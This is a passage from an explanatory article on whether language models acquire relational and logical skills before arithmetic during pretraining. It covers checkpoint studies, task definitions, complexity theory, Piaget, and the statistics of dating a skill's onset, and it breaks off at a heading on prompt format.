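# Do transformers learn relations and logic before arithmetic during pretraining?

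## The claim and the background needed to judge it

A 2026 study of four families of open language models reported that simple logical operations appeared earlier in training than multi-step arithmetic. The order was much the same across models, which raised the question of whether transformers in general learn relations and logic before arithmetic.

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets the network use earlier parts of the text to compute what comes next. Here, a relational task means identifying how things are related, such as who gave the book to whom. A logical task means working out what follows from given statements, and an arithmetic task means calculating a result.

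### How a language model learns

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this prediction over hundreds of billions or even trillions of tokens. It includes no separate lessons in logic or arithmetic, so the model learns either one only as far as doing so improves its predictions.

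The loss measures how bad those predictions are. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact stood at position $t$, the loss over $N$ tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t$$

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. In each training step, an algorithm processes a batch of text and then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. A model can go from failing at addition to mastering it while the loss curve hardly moves, because the loss is an average over all tokens and the answer to an addition problem is one token among thousands. Finding out when a model learned a skill therefore requires testing for that skill directly.

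To find out when a model learns a skill, testers need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. They put the same questions to a series of checkpoints and look for the point where the answers become correct. A checkpoint from pretraining has not been trained to follow instructions, so testers usually write out a few solved examples and then an unsolved one, and let the model continue. Given "cat, cats; box, boxes; mouse," a capable model continues with "mice".

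This method requires a model that has already learned to use examples in a prompt. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes an analysis by Catherine Olsson and colleagues of 34 transformers, in which every model with more than one layer acquired this ability rather abruptly, at about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before that point, testing with examples will probably show failure on most tasks, whatever the model has already learned.

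Runs also differ in size, which researchers count in parameters (another word for weights), and in seed, the random starting point that fixes the initial weights and usually the order of the text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the seed by comparing ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The learning curves were largely alike. Accuracy began to rise around step 1,000, at about 2 billion tokens, whatever the seed, and only two of the fifty runs stood out, both of them 410-million-parameter runs in which the loss had suddenly spiked. But by the end of training, the answers of two runs of the same size agreed at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical answers. The seed therefore affects which questions a small model gets right much more than how many, and on a test of a dozen questions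 this could easily change when a skill seems to appear.

### Why the evidence comes from a few open model series

Companies that sell language models rarely publish anything from the middle of training, and many downloadable models include only the final weights. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the notable open releases since 2021 and found that they disclosed less over time. Without data from the middle of training, researchers interested in how skills develop must either study only the final model or train one from scratch. *Crystal* (2024) points out that having to train from scratch restricts this work to those who can afford it.

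Pythia, a series of language models from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 public checkpoints per model. Earlier public series had at most thirty, according to *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which lists one per model for GPT-2 and T5, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and thirty for GPT-Neo. One Pythia checkpoint dates from before training, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covered about 2.1 million tokens. All eight model sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large Pythia model cannot come from the data.

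The training text is also public, so researchers can run experiments as well as observe. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7 or 21 percent of some training runs after making most of the pronouns in the text feminine, and a standard measure of gender bias fell. In principle, anyone could change the sums or syllogisms in the text and retrain a model in the same way.

Other groups have since applied the approach to larger and newer models. Liu and colleagues released Amber and CrystalCoder under the LLM360 name. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) produces the OLMo models, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the second generation. The institute's newest series, Olmicro, dates from 30 November 2026.

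| Series | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model |
| Amber | 6.7 billion | 1.26 trillion | 360 |
| CrystalCoder | 6.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | 143 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | about 4 to 6 trillion | thousands |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.42 to 5.07 trillion | 1,707 in all |

Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents its series of models as a modern successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent and one fifth use full attention, so the order in which its models learn skills would be indirect evidence about transformers.

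Researchers have few models to choose from when they want to follow one through training. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the November 2025 announcement of the third OLMo generation, said that few organizations release fully open models at that scale and named Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as others. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 because its authors knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints. Much of what people say about how transformers in general develop therefore rests on the same few training runs.

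Even a long series of checkpoints can have none from the period when a skill is learned. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of early changes in the output layer, could not use several series for this reason. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. If a model learned to judge a negation at 110 billion tokens and to add at 170 billion, a series as coarse as SmolLM3's could show both skills first appearing at the same checkpoint.

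### Two senses of "emerge"

Writers on language models use "emerge" in two senses. In the first, a skill emerges during training, so later checkpoints of a model pass a task that earlier ones fail. This change is sometimes sudden and sometimes, as in grokking, comes long after the model has fitted its training examples. In the second, a skill emerges with scale, so large models succeed at a task that small models fail even at the end of their training. Kendiukhov gives multistep arithmetic as a standard example of the second sense.

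The claim that transformers learn logic before arithmetic is about the order in which a model acquires these skills during training. That order can differ from the order in which the skills appear as model size increases, so showing that small finished models can do logic but not arithmetic does not establish the claim. The invented figures below give the point in training, in billions of tokens, at which each of three models first passes a test.

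| Task | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a negation | never | 120 | 60 |
| Adding two one-digit numbers | 200 | 150 | 90 |

During training, the medium and large models each learn negation before addition. Comparing only the finished models would suggest the opposite order, because even the small model can add.

In Kendiukhov's account, pretraining loss links the two usages because a model stays at chance on a hard task until its loss has fallen far enough, whether through more parameters or more training. If loss alone determined a model's skills, the reversal in the table above would be impossible. The small model's final loss would be low enough for addition but too high for negation, so negation would require a lower loss than addition. A larger model's loss passes through the same values as it falls, so that model would have to learn addition first.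 The two orders can therefore differ only if size matters in some way that loss does not capture. Biderman and colleagues found a change that depended on both size and training time. After 65,000 steps, a little under halfway through training, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on tasks whose terms were frequent in the training text. Earlier checkpoints of the same models showed no such pattern, and smaller models largely lacked it even at the end of training.

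Comparisons across model sizes also depend on the random seed more than they appear to. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, repeating this with hundreds of seeds. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. With only one run per size, the skill would have seemed to appear suddenly at a particular size, and a different seed would have changed which size that was. One run per size is the usual practice, and it is all that Pythia offers above 410 million parameters. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the count of fully correct answers with a continuous measure based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain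 them.

### Four readings of the claim

"Transformers learn relations and logic before arithmetic" can mean at least four things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

1. In the runs that researchers have observed, models solved the logical and relational tasks in the test before the arithmetic ones.
2. The task families as such come in that order, so that a logical task precedes an arithmetic task of equal difficulty.
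3. Relational and logical skill is a prerequisite of arithmetic: without it, a model learns arithmetic late or not at all.
4. The order holds whatever the data mixture, that is, whatever the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data.

Someone can accept the observed order without accepting much of the rest of the claim, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a tester asks one model two kinds of question throughout pretraining. A logic question is "If it rains, the street is wet. It is raining. Is the street wet?" and an arithmetic question is "Take 6, add 7, multiply by 3." The observed order is logic first if the model answers the logic questions reliably from 50 billion tokens on and the arithmetic questions from 400 billion.

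Now the tester adds two more tasks. The model learned single-digit addition at 40 billion tokens, but learned to make deductions from five premises, some of them irrelevant, only at 600 billion. The original result came from pairing an easy logical task with a harder arithmetic one, and neither family as a whole comes first. Next, the tester retrains the model without any text that contains if-then reasoning. The retrained model fails the street question but still learns the three-number calculation at 400 billion tokens, so the logical skill was not a prerequisite. In a last run, worked sums make up a tenth of the training text, and the model learns the calculation at 30 billion tokens, before the street question, which shows that the order depended on the training mixture. The first observation is still correct for the run it described.

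Parts of this story match results from real models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that none of their models, up to 410 million parameters, did better than guessing on LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning exam questions. A model of that size might well pass a test on "and" and "or" early in training, but it would be odd to report from that result that it had learned logic.

The data mixture is also a real concern. In the main pretraining stage of OLMo 2, web pages made up over 95 percent of the text. The two sources devoted to mathematics, a set of mathematical web pages and a set of code for proofs, came to 24 billion of 3.9 trillion tokens, or about 0.6 percent. Walsh and colleagues then added an annealing stage, which they call mid-training, with a falling learning rate and selected data. They included synthetic mathematics in it because the model was still weak at mathematics. If arithmetic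 improves late in such a model, one of the reasons is that its developers added this data late. Amber's mixture had more code, about 23 percent, but was also mostly web text. Agreement between these series shows that the order holds under moderate changes in the data, but not what would happen if arithmetic were common from the start.

The prerequisite reading and the data reading are connected and easy to confuse. If a model could not learn arithmetic without logic, no data mixture could reverse the order, though some might prevent the model from ever learning arithmetic. If missing logic only slowed arithmetic down, a mixture with enough arithmetic could still reverse the order. But even if logic came first under every mixture anyone tried, that would not show that arithmetic depends on it. Logical tasks might simply be easier to learn, in which case removing them would not harm arithmetic.

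## What relational, logical and arithmetic competence mean

Any finding that logic precedes arithmetic depends on which tasks count as logic and which as arithmetic. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported that order in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* Their task list has headings for logic and arithmetic but none for relations, and they put "Who received the apples?" under reading comprehension. Other researchers classify tasks differently. *Logic Before Language* (2026) puts a question about who arrived before whom under "compositional", and *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) treats sorting numbers as arithmetic. In *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024) used four sets of tasks, including numerical ability and fluid reasoning, but called none of them logic.

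### Three definitions

One way to define the families is to ask what a tester can change in a question without changing the answer.

A task is logical if it asks what follows from given statements because of their connectives ("not", "and", "or", "if") and quantifiers ("all", "some", "no"). An inference is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The tester can replace the other words without changing the answer, as long as the same word always gets the same replacement. One of Liu and colleagues' questions, taken from a 1976 set of psychological tests, is whether cats must have purple tails if all birds have purple tails and all cats are birds. The inference is valid, even though both premises and the conclusion are false.

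A task is relational if the answer depends on how the things in the question are related, through one relation or a chain of them. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. This inference works with any three names but fails if "is the mother of" replaces "is taller than", so a tester can change the names but must keep the relation.

A task is arithmetic if the answer is a number that one has to compute from other numbers. Changing one of those numbers usually changes the answer, while replacing the objects being counted, such as apples with pears, does not.

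| Family | Easy | Harder | Harder still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Alice gave Bob five apples. Who received them? | Ann is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cal. Is Ann taller than Cal? | Ruth is Sam's mother, Sam is Uma's father, and Uma is Vic's mother. What is Ruth to Vic? |
| Logical | A is true. B is true. Is "A and B" true? | If it rains, the ground gets wet. It rains. Does the ground get wet? | All birds have purple tails. All cats are birds. Do all cats have purple tails? |
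| Arithmetic | What is 5 + 3? | Add 3 and 4, then multiply by 2. | Start with 10, subtract 3, then multiply by 4. |

The logical and arithmetic questions are lightly reworded from the list by Liu and colleagues. Their difficulty is graded only within each row, so the hardest logical question may not be as hard as the hardest arithmetic one.

### Competence and test scores

Competence means having a rule that covers new cases, while a test score is only the share of correct answers on the cases the tester chose. A model could memorize all 100 sums of two one-digit numbers. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, so a model that adds randomly chosen pairs correctly is unlikely to have memorized the answers. The form of the answer also affects how many questions a model can get right by guessing. Liu and colleagues tested negation, conjunction and the conditional with twelve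 true-or-false questions each. Guessing would get about half of these right, but it would almost never give the correct answer to an arithmetic question whose answer is a number such as 28.

Scores can also understate competence. In a well-known test by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, a child sees several roses and a few other flowers and is asked whether there are more roses or more flowers. Young children often answer "roses". They may not understand that roses count as flowers, or they may take the odd question to be comparing the roses with the *other* flowers. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) revisit this test in a review that criticizes Piaget but accepts some of his basic tenets. Similarly, an early checkpoint may have learned a logical rule but fail a question about it because it misinterprets the prompt.

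### Tasks that belong to two families

Which is larger, 347 or 352? The inputs are numbers and so is the answer, which suggests arithmetic. But nobody has to calculate anything. One compares the digits from the left until two of them differ, exactly as one would put two words in alphabetical order. The maximum of a list is the same kind of task. It survives any relabelling that preserves order: for every increasing function $g$,

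$$\max(g(a), g(b)) = g(\max(a, b))$$

Squaring positive numbers keeps them in order but does not preserve addition, since 2 + 3 = 5 but 4 + 9 is not 25. By this test, comparing numbers and finding a maximum are relational tasks that happen to use numbers, and a training experiment that sets MAX against ADD compares an ordering task with a calculation. The line between ordering and arithmetic is still a matter of choice. The transformers in *Shattered Compositionality* learned to sort four numbers of three or four digits, and they picked up the lengths of the numbers before they could predict any digit correctly. One could call that early arithmetic or early ordering.

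Parity asks whether the number of ones in a string such as 10110 is odd. Counting the ones and dividing by two makes it arithmetic. It is also the exclusive-or of the bits, a connective that is true of two statements when exactly one of them is true, so the same function is equally a piece of logic. (Whether 4,738 is an even number is a different and much easier question, because only the last digit matters.)

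Word problems combine families of competence. One problem in Liu and colleagues' arithmetic list is to find how much zinc is in 45 pounds of brass, given that brass is two parts copper to one part zinc. The solver has to use the relation between the quantities to work out that the whole has three parts, and then do an easy division, 45 by 3. A wrong answer could come from a mistake in either step. Other questions, such as "John gave 5 apples to Mary. How many apples did John give?", have a number for an answer but require no arithmetic.

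Transitive inference, as in the question about Ann, Ben and Cal, depends on the fact that if one person is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, then the first is taller than the third. The two premises do not state this fact, so the conclusion does not follow from their form alone. If the tester adds it as a third premise, the inference becomes logically valid. Whether the task is relational or logical can therefore depend on one sentence in the prompt.

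### Why no family is easier throughout

One family may be harder than another regardless of which tasks are chosen. Complexity theory, the study of the resources that a computation requires, can test this idea. One of its standard tools is the Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into an output bit. (Boolean circuits are different from the circuits that researchers find inside language models.) The size of a Boolean circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is roughly the number of steps when gates can work in parallel.

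The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, with a size that grows no faster than some power of the input length. A gate may have any number of inputs. Adding two numbers is in AC⁰, which is surprising at first, since a carry can travel through the whole sum. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the bits of two binary numbers in column $i$, counted from the right. Column $i$ receives a carry exactly when

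$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(a_j \wedge b_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k \vee b_k)\Big)$$

When two binary numbers are added, a carry reaches a column if some column further right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1. A circuit can check all those columns at once, so its depth stays the same however long the numbers get.

*Parity, Circuits, and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Furst, Saxe and Sipser, 1984) proved that parity is outside AC⁰. Multiplication is also outside AC⁰, because a circuit that multiplies can be used to compute parity. For example, in decimal notation, 1011 × 1111 = 1,123,221, and the middle digit, 3, is the number of ones in 1011. The same method works for longer strings with enough zeros between the digits. Converting one problem into another in this way is called a reduction. *Constant Depth Reducibility* (Chandra, Stockmeyer and Vishkin, 1984) gave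 constant-depth reductions among parity, sorting, multiplication, graph connectivity and other common problems.

Parity and multiplication are both in TC⁰, which is AC⁰ with threshold gates added. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a given number of its inputs are on, so it can count. Long multiplication ends with adding many numbers, and threshold gates can do most of that addition by counting the ones in every column in parallel.

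The next class, NC¹, uses gates with two inputs and allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Evaluating a Boolean formula means finding the truth value of an expression such as "(A and not B) or (C and (B or D))", given the values of its letters. Buss (1987) proved in *The Boolean formula value problem is in ALOGTIME* that this problem is complete for alternating logarithmic time, the uniform version of NC¹. Complete means that the problem is in the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it.

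Deciding whether a chain of a one-way relation, such as "is a parent of", links two people in a large network is complete for NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess. To check whether Ruth is an ancestor of Vic, the machine guesses the next child at each step and stores only the current person and the number of steps so far. Path-finding is also as hard as any problem in NL, because such a machine accepts an input exactly when a path leads from its starting state to an accepting state. The known inclusions are AC⁰ ⊂ TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹ ⊆ NL.

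| Task | Family | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Arithmetic | AC⁰ |
| Comparing two numbers | Relational | AC⁰ |
| Parity | Logical and arithmetic | TC⁰, outside AC⁰ |
| Multiplying two numbers | Arithmetic | TC⁰, outside AC⁰ |
| Evaluating a Boolean formula | Logical | NC¹-complete |
| Following a one-way relation through a graph | Relational | NL-complete |

One arithmetic task is in the lowest class and one relational task is in the highest, the reverse of the order the claim would suggest. But some relational tasks are also in the lowest class, and multiplication is in a higher class than comparison. Nested problems are similar across families. *An optimal parallel algorithm for formula evaluation* (Buss, Cook and colleagues, 1990) extends its method for Boolean formulas to arithmetic formulas, which have the same tree-like structure.

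The classes describe only how difficulty grows with the length of the input, so they do not distinguish between the questions in the table of examples. Each of those questions has a small, fixed size, and a circuit could store the answers.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in a single pass, without writing out steps, can only solve problems in TC⁰. They assumed the network's numbers have about log *n* bits of precision for an input of *n* tokens, which is enough to point to any position in the text. Roughly, the bound holds because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each layer processes all tokens in parallel, and threshold gates can do the sums inside a layer at constant depth. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightened the result by showing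 that a sentence of first-order logic with an added quantifier for "most" can express anything such a transformer computes, including any arithmetic it does.

The bound permits addition, parity and multiplication but, as an upper limit, doesn't guarantee them. It rules out Boolean formulas of unlimited length if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, and unlimited chains of one-way relations if TC⁰ is smaller than NL. Statements about which of these separations are open need a date, because AI systems have settled many questions in the field since March 2026. That month, *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) still left open whether TC⁰ can handle a related task, tracking prerequisites through a deep tree of concepts. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists some of the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, including a proof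 that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

In practice, the questions that testers ask are far too small to reach the bound. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that 32 layers, the depth of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, are enough to decide whether two points are connected in any graph of up to 128 points, and that 80 layers are enough for up to 2.1 billion points. At least one way of building a transformer that follows relations puts arithmetic first. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, seven layers divide small whole numbers, and later steps use the results to move information to the right place.

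The ability to express a function also doesn't determine when a model learns it. The architecture stays fixed during training, so the set of functions the model could express can't by itself explain why it learns one skill at 50 billion tokens and another at 400 billion. Training has to find weights that work, and it may not find them even when they exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) found that transformers learn a real algorithm for connectivity only if they have the right training data.

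Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize. The depth required by expressivity theory closely matched the depth the models needed to learn these languages in practice. A model will never learn a skill it cannot express, but the theory does not predict the order in which it will learn the skills it can express.

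### Piaget and the idea that number contains order

In a 1941 book on how children develop an understanding of number, Piaget and his colleague Alina Szeminska argued that number is built from simpler abilities. In the Centre Jean Piaget's (2024) summary, number is a synthesis of classifying and ordering. Treating five pebbles as members of a class means ignoring their differences, so nothing distinguishes one pebble from another. Ordering them makes them distinct again, as first, second, third and so on. Counting needs both abilities because its units are interchangeable but each has its own place in the order.

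Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead defined a number through classes alone, as the class of all classes whose members can be paired off one to one. Piaget (1968), in *Genetic Epistemology*, asked whether children's idea of number rests only on such pairing or on another operation as well, and thought that answering this required studying children. He described a mathematician who, as a small boy, counted ten pebbles in a row from left to right, then from right to left, then around a circle, and was astonished to get ten every time. Piaget thought the boy learned this from his own actions, because the pebbles had no order until he put them in a line.

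If arithmetic competence includes order in this way, "relations before arithmetic" is partly true by definition. Suppose that someone counts as competent in arithmetic only if they can both order numbers and calculate with them. Then the onset $t$ of arithmetic is the later of the two:

$$t_{\text{arithmetic}} = \max(t_{\text{order}}, t_{\text{calculation}}) \geq t_{\text{order}}$$

No training run could contradict this, and so no training run could support it either.

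Defining arithmetic as computing numbers from numbers mostly avoids the problem. Under this definition, a model that adds 47 and 38 correctly is doing arithmetic even if it cannot identify the larger number. The separation is imperfect because carrying requires determining whether 7 + 8 reaches ten, which is a judgement of order. However, a model could make that judgement using a stored table of one-digit sums, which would not help it identify the larger of two numbers.

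The evidence on children does not show a simple progression from order to number. *The Development of Size Sequencing Skills* (McGonigle-Chalmers and Kusel, 2019) reports that children do not spontaneously arrange objects in strict order of size until they are about seven, and that many can do small sums before then. Researchers have even suspected that ordering depends on number, and that younger children order objects poorly because they do not fully grasp the mathematical unit. *The intra-propositional operations and number* found both an ordinal component (place in a sequence) and a cardinal component (how many) in children's understanding of number, but the two together did not explain how the children performed on numerical tasks.

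It is also unclear how far any sequence in children would carry over to language models. Shah and colleagues compared ten model families with children's development and found that the resemblance was greatest during a limited window of training and did not increase afterward.

Even if entirely right, Piaget's account covers only part of the claim about transformers. The account concerns ordering, as in "more than", and whether one class includes another, as in "all roses are flowers". It gives no reason to expect a model to master if-then inference or family relations before sums.

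It is still unclear whether models learn to order numbers before they learn to calculate with them, when testers score the two skills separately and match them for difficulty. Either could come first. Liu and colleagues built some of their tasks by chaining simpler ones, and models reached the accuracy threshold on a few of the chained tasks before they reached it on the component tasks. It is also unclear whether a model that never learned to say which of 47 and 38 is larger could still learn to add them.

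## How to date the moment a skill is acquired

Accuracy on a task usually climbs over a long stretch of training, often with setbacks, so researchers have to choose a criterion for when the model has acquired the skill. They call the point at which the model first meets that criterion the onset, or the emergence time. Researchers who apply different criteria to the same scores can report opposite orders of acquisition. In the invented scores below, the logic test has yes/no questions, on which guessing gives 50 percent, and the arithmetic test requires a number.

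| Billions of tokens | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 55% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| Arithmetic | 5% | 30% | 60% | 85% | 95% |

| Criterion | Onset of logic | Onset of arithmetic | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 50 | 200 | Logic |
| Above 80% | 400 | 300 | Arithmetic |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 200 | 300 | Logic |
| Halfway from guessing to a perfect score | 300 | 200 | Arithmetic |

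### Absolute and relative thresholds

Liu and colleagues used two kinds of criterion. An absolute threshold is a fixed accuracy $\theta$, such as 80 percent, for every model. A relative threshold is a fraction $\alpha$ of the best accuracy that the same model ever reaches on the task. If $a(t)$ is the accuracy at checkpoint $t$, the two onsets are

$$t_{\text{abs}} = \min\{t : a(t) > \theta\}, \qquad t_{\text{rel}} = \min\{t : a(t) \geq \alpha \max_s a(s)\}$$

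With an absolute threshold, a weak model may have no onset for some tasks, and the tester must decide how to rank those tasks. A relative threshold gives an onset to every model that scores above zero, but that onset may mean little. If $\alpha$ is one half, a model that peaks at 10 percent on addition "acquires" addition at 5 percent. Further training can also move a relative onset by raising the best score. Liu and colleagues found a consistent order across models only with absolute thresholds.

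Neither kind accounts for guessing. If a model's best score on a yes/no test is 90 percent, half of that is 45 percent, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Rescaling the scores to $(a - c)/(1 - c)$ helps, where $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give. An accuracy of 80 percent then becomes 0.6 on a yes/no test and 0.73 on a test with four options. It stays at about 0.8 when the answer is a number that is too hard to guess.

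### Guessing on a test of twelve questions

Rescaling corrects the average effect of guessing but not the luck of a short test. On twelve true-or-false questions, as in three of Liu and colleagues' logic tests, a score above 80 percent means at least ten right answers. A model that guesses achieves this with probability

$$\frac{\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}} = \frac{66+12+1}{4096} = \frac{79}{4096} \approx 1.9\%$$

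A guesser passes a single test only about 2 percent of the time, but the tester repeats the test at every checkpoint and records the first pass. Over twenty independent checkpoints, the chance of at least one false pass is $1-(1-79/4096)^{20}$, or about 32 percent. With a threshold of 50 percent, seven right answers are enough. A guesser gets them at about 39 percent of checkpoints and has a 77 percent chance of doing so within the first three. Lucky guesses therefore make logic seem to be learned earlier than it is, and they have no comparable effect on arithmetic when the answers are numbers.

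Real checkpoints are not independent, because neighbouring ones have similar weights and are tested on the same twelve questions. A lucky answer at one checkpoint therefore tends to recur at the next. This lowers the chance of at least one false pass to somewhere between 1.9 and 32 percent, but it makes a false pass last longer. If the guesses never changed during a run, 39 percent of runs would beat the 50 percent threshold at every checkpoint and the rest would never beat it.

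An early checkpoint may also answer "True" to every question, so its score is the share of questions whose answer is "True". With six such questions out of twelve, it scores exactly 50 percent and doesn't pass a threshold that requires more than 50 percent. With seven, every such checkpoint passes that threshold, and with ten, it passes the 80 percent threshold too.

Short tests can also make a skill appear to start later than it did. A model that would get 80 percent of all such questions right scores at least ten out of twelve only 56 percent of the time. On 100 questions with equal numbers of true and false answers, a model that guesses has less than a one in a billion chance of scoring at least 80 percent.

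### One crossing or a lasting one

A tester can require the model to stay above the threshold for several checkpoints in a row. Liu and colleagues tried a version with three. For a model that is only guessing, tested independently at twenty checkpoints, this cuts the risk of a false onset at an 80 percent threshold from about one in three to about one in 8,000. It helps much less at a 50 percent threshold, where the model still has a 53 percent chance of passing three times in a row.

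Scores can swing widely between checkpoints even when guessing plays no part. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 subtraction problems with a decoy. The solved examples in the prompt had the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the next problem was 68 − 60. A model that continues the pattern outputs 4 instead of 8. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

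The model could probably both subtract and continue a pattern, and the balance between the two kept shifting. It is less likely that the model forgot how to subtract and then relearned it, because its scores stayed stable on ten ordinary sets of questions, including mathematical word problems. The shifts were also not just jitter from one update to the next, since a single further training step hardly changed the behaviour. A first crossing therefore dates when calculation first outweighed pattern continuation, and a lasting crossing dates when it began to do so consistently. Some tests never had a lasting crossing.

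In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found no such reversals when they tested small Pythia models on single prompts, such as one that requires repeating an earlier sequence. They assumed that once a model gets the next token right, it keeps getting it right, and checked that this held. They could therefore find the onset by binary search, testing a checkpoint in the middle and then continuing in the earlier or later half, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. On Wen and colleagues' decoy problems, the same search could stop at any one of several crossings.

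### Steps, tokens or loss

Within one run, counting steps or tokens gives the same order of skills, because both only increase. Between runs, the two counts can differ. At step 10,000, a Pythia model has trained on about 21 billion tokens, while a model with batches twice as large has trained on 42 billion. Counting tokens accounts for this difference in batch size but not for computation per token, which is roughly thirty times higher for a 12-billion-parameter model than for one with 410 million parameters.

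Some researchers therefore use the pretraining loss to measure progress. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models had the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same architecture. When Du and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss, models of every size fell on nearly the same curve. Accuracy rose from the start on eight of the twelve sets of questions, but on the other four, which were English and Chinese versions of broad exams and school mathematics problems, it stayed near the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. By this measure, the models began to improve on the exams and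 the mathematics at about the same point, although the two kinds of question have little in common.

The loss value of 2.2 doesn't carry over to another series of models, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, with a total loss of 200. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 80, the losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. Loss also depends on the kind of text, because some text is easier to predict. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on one public text, with a correction for vocabulary.

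Loss cannot replace direct tests of a skill. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), loss fell smoothly while different points of grammar improved at different checkpoints.

### The gap between checkpoints

Checkpoints can only place a skill's onset between the last checkpoint that failed and the first that passed. Baherwani and colleagues report the midpoint of that interval, which for most of Pythia's training can be wrong by at most 500 steps, or about a billion tokens. Liu and colleagues used about twenty checkpoints per model, from up to the first trillion tokens of training, and give their spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens. That spacing roughly fits Pythia's 300 billion tokens, but twenty evenly spaced checkpoints over a full trillion would be 50 billion apart.

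Checkpoints this far apart can hide the order in which several skills appear. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model every 1,000 steps using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from the model's internal activations. With a detection threshold of 60 percent, probes could identify morally loaded words at step 1,000, the sentiment of a sentence at step 2,000, moral differences that depend on several words at step 5,000, and faulty grammar at step 6,000. All four onsets fell within 13 billion tokens, so they would appear simultaneous in a series with a checkpoint every 20 billion.

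Even closely spaced checkpoints did not show which skill came first in every pair. Across four random seeds, the onset for the moral differences ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000, a range that includes the onset for grammar. Reblitz-Richardson also warns against treating the order of these onsets as the order in which a model comes to understand each skill, because the onsets depend on how easily the answer can be inferred from single words.

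### The format of the prompt

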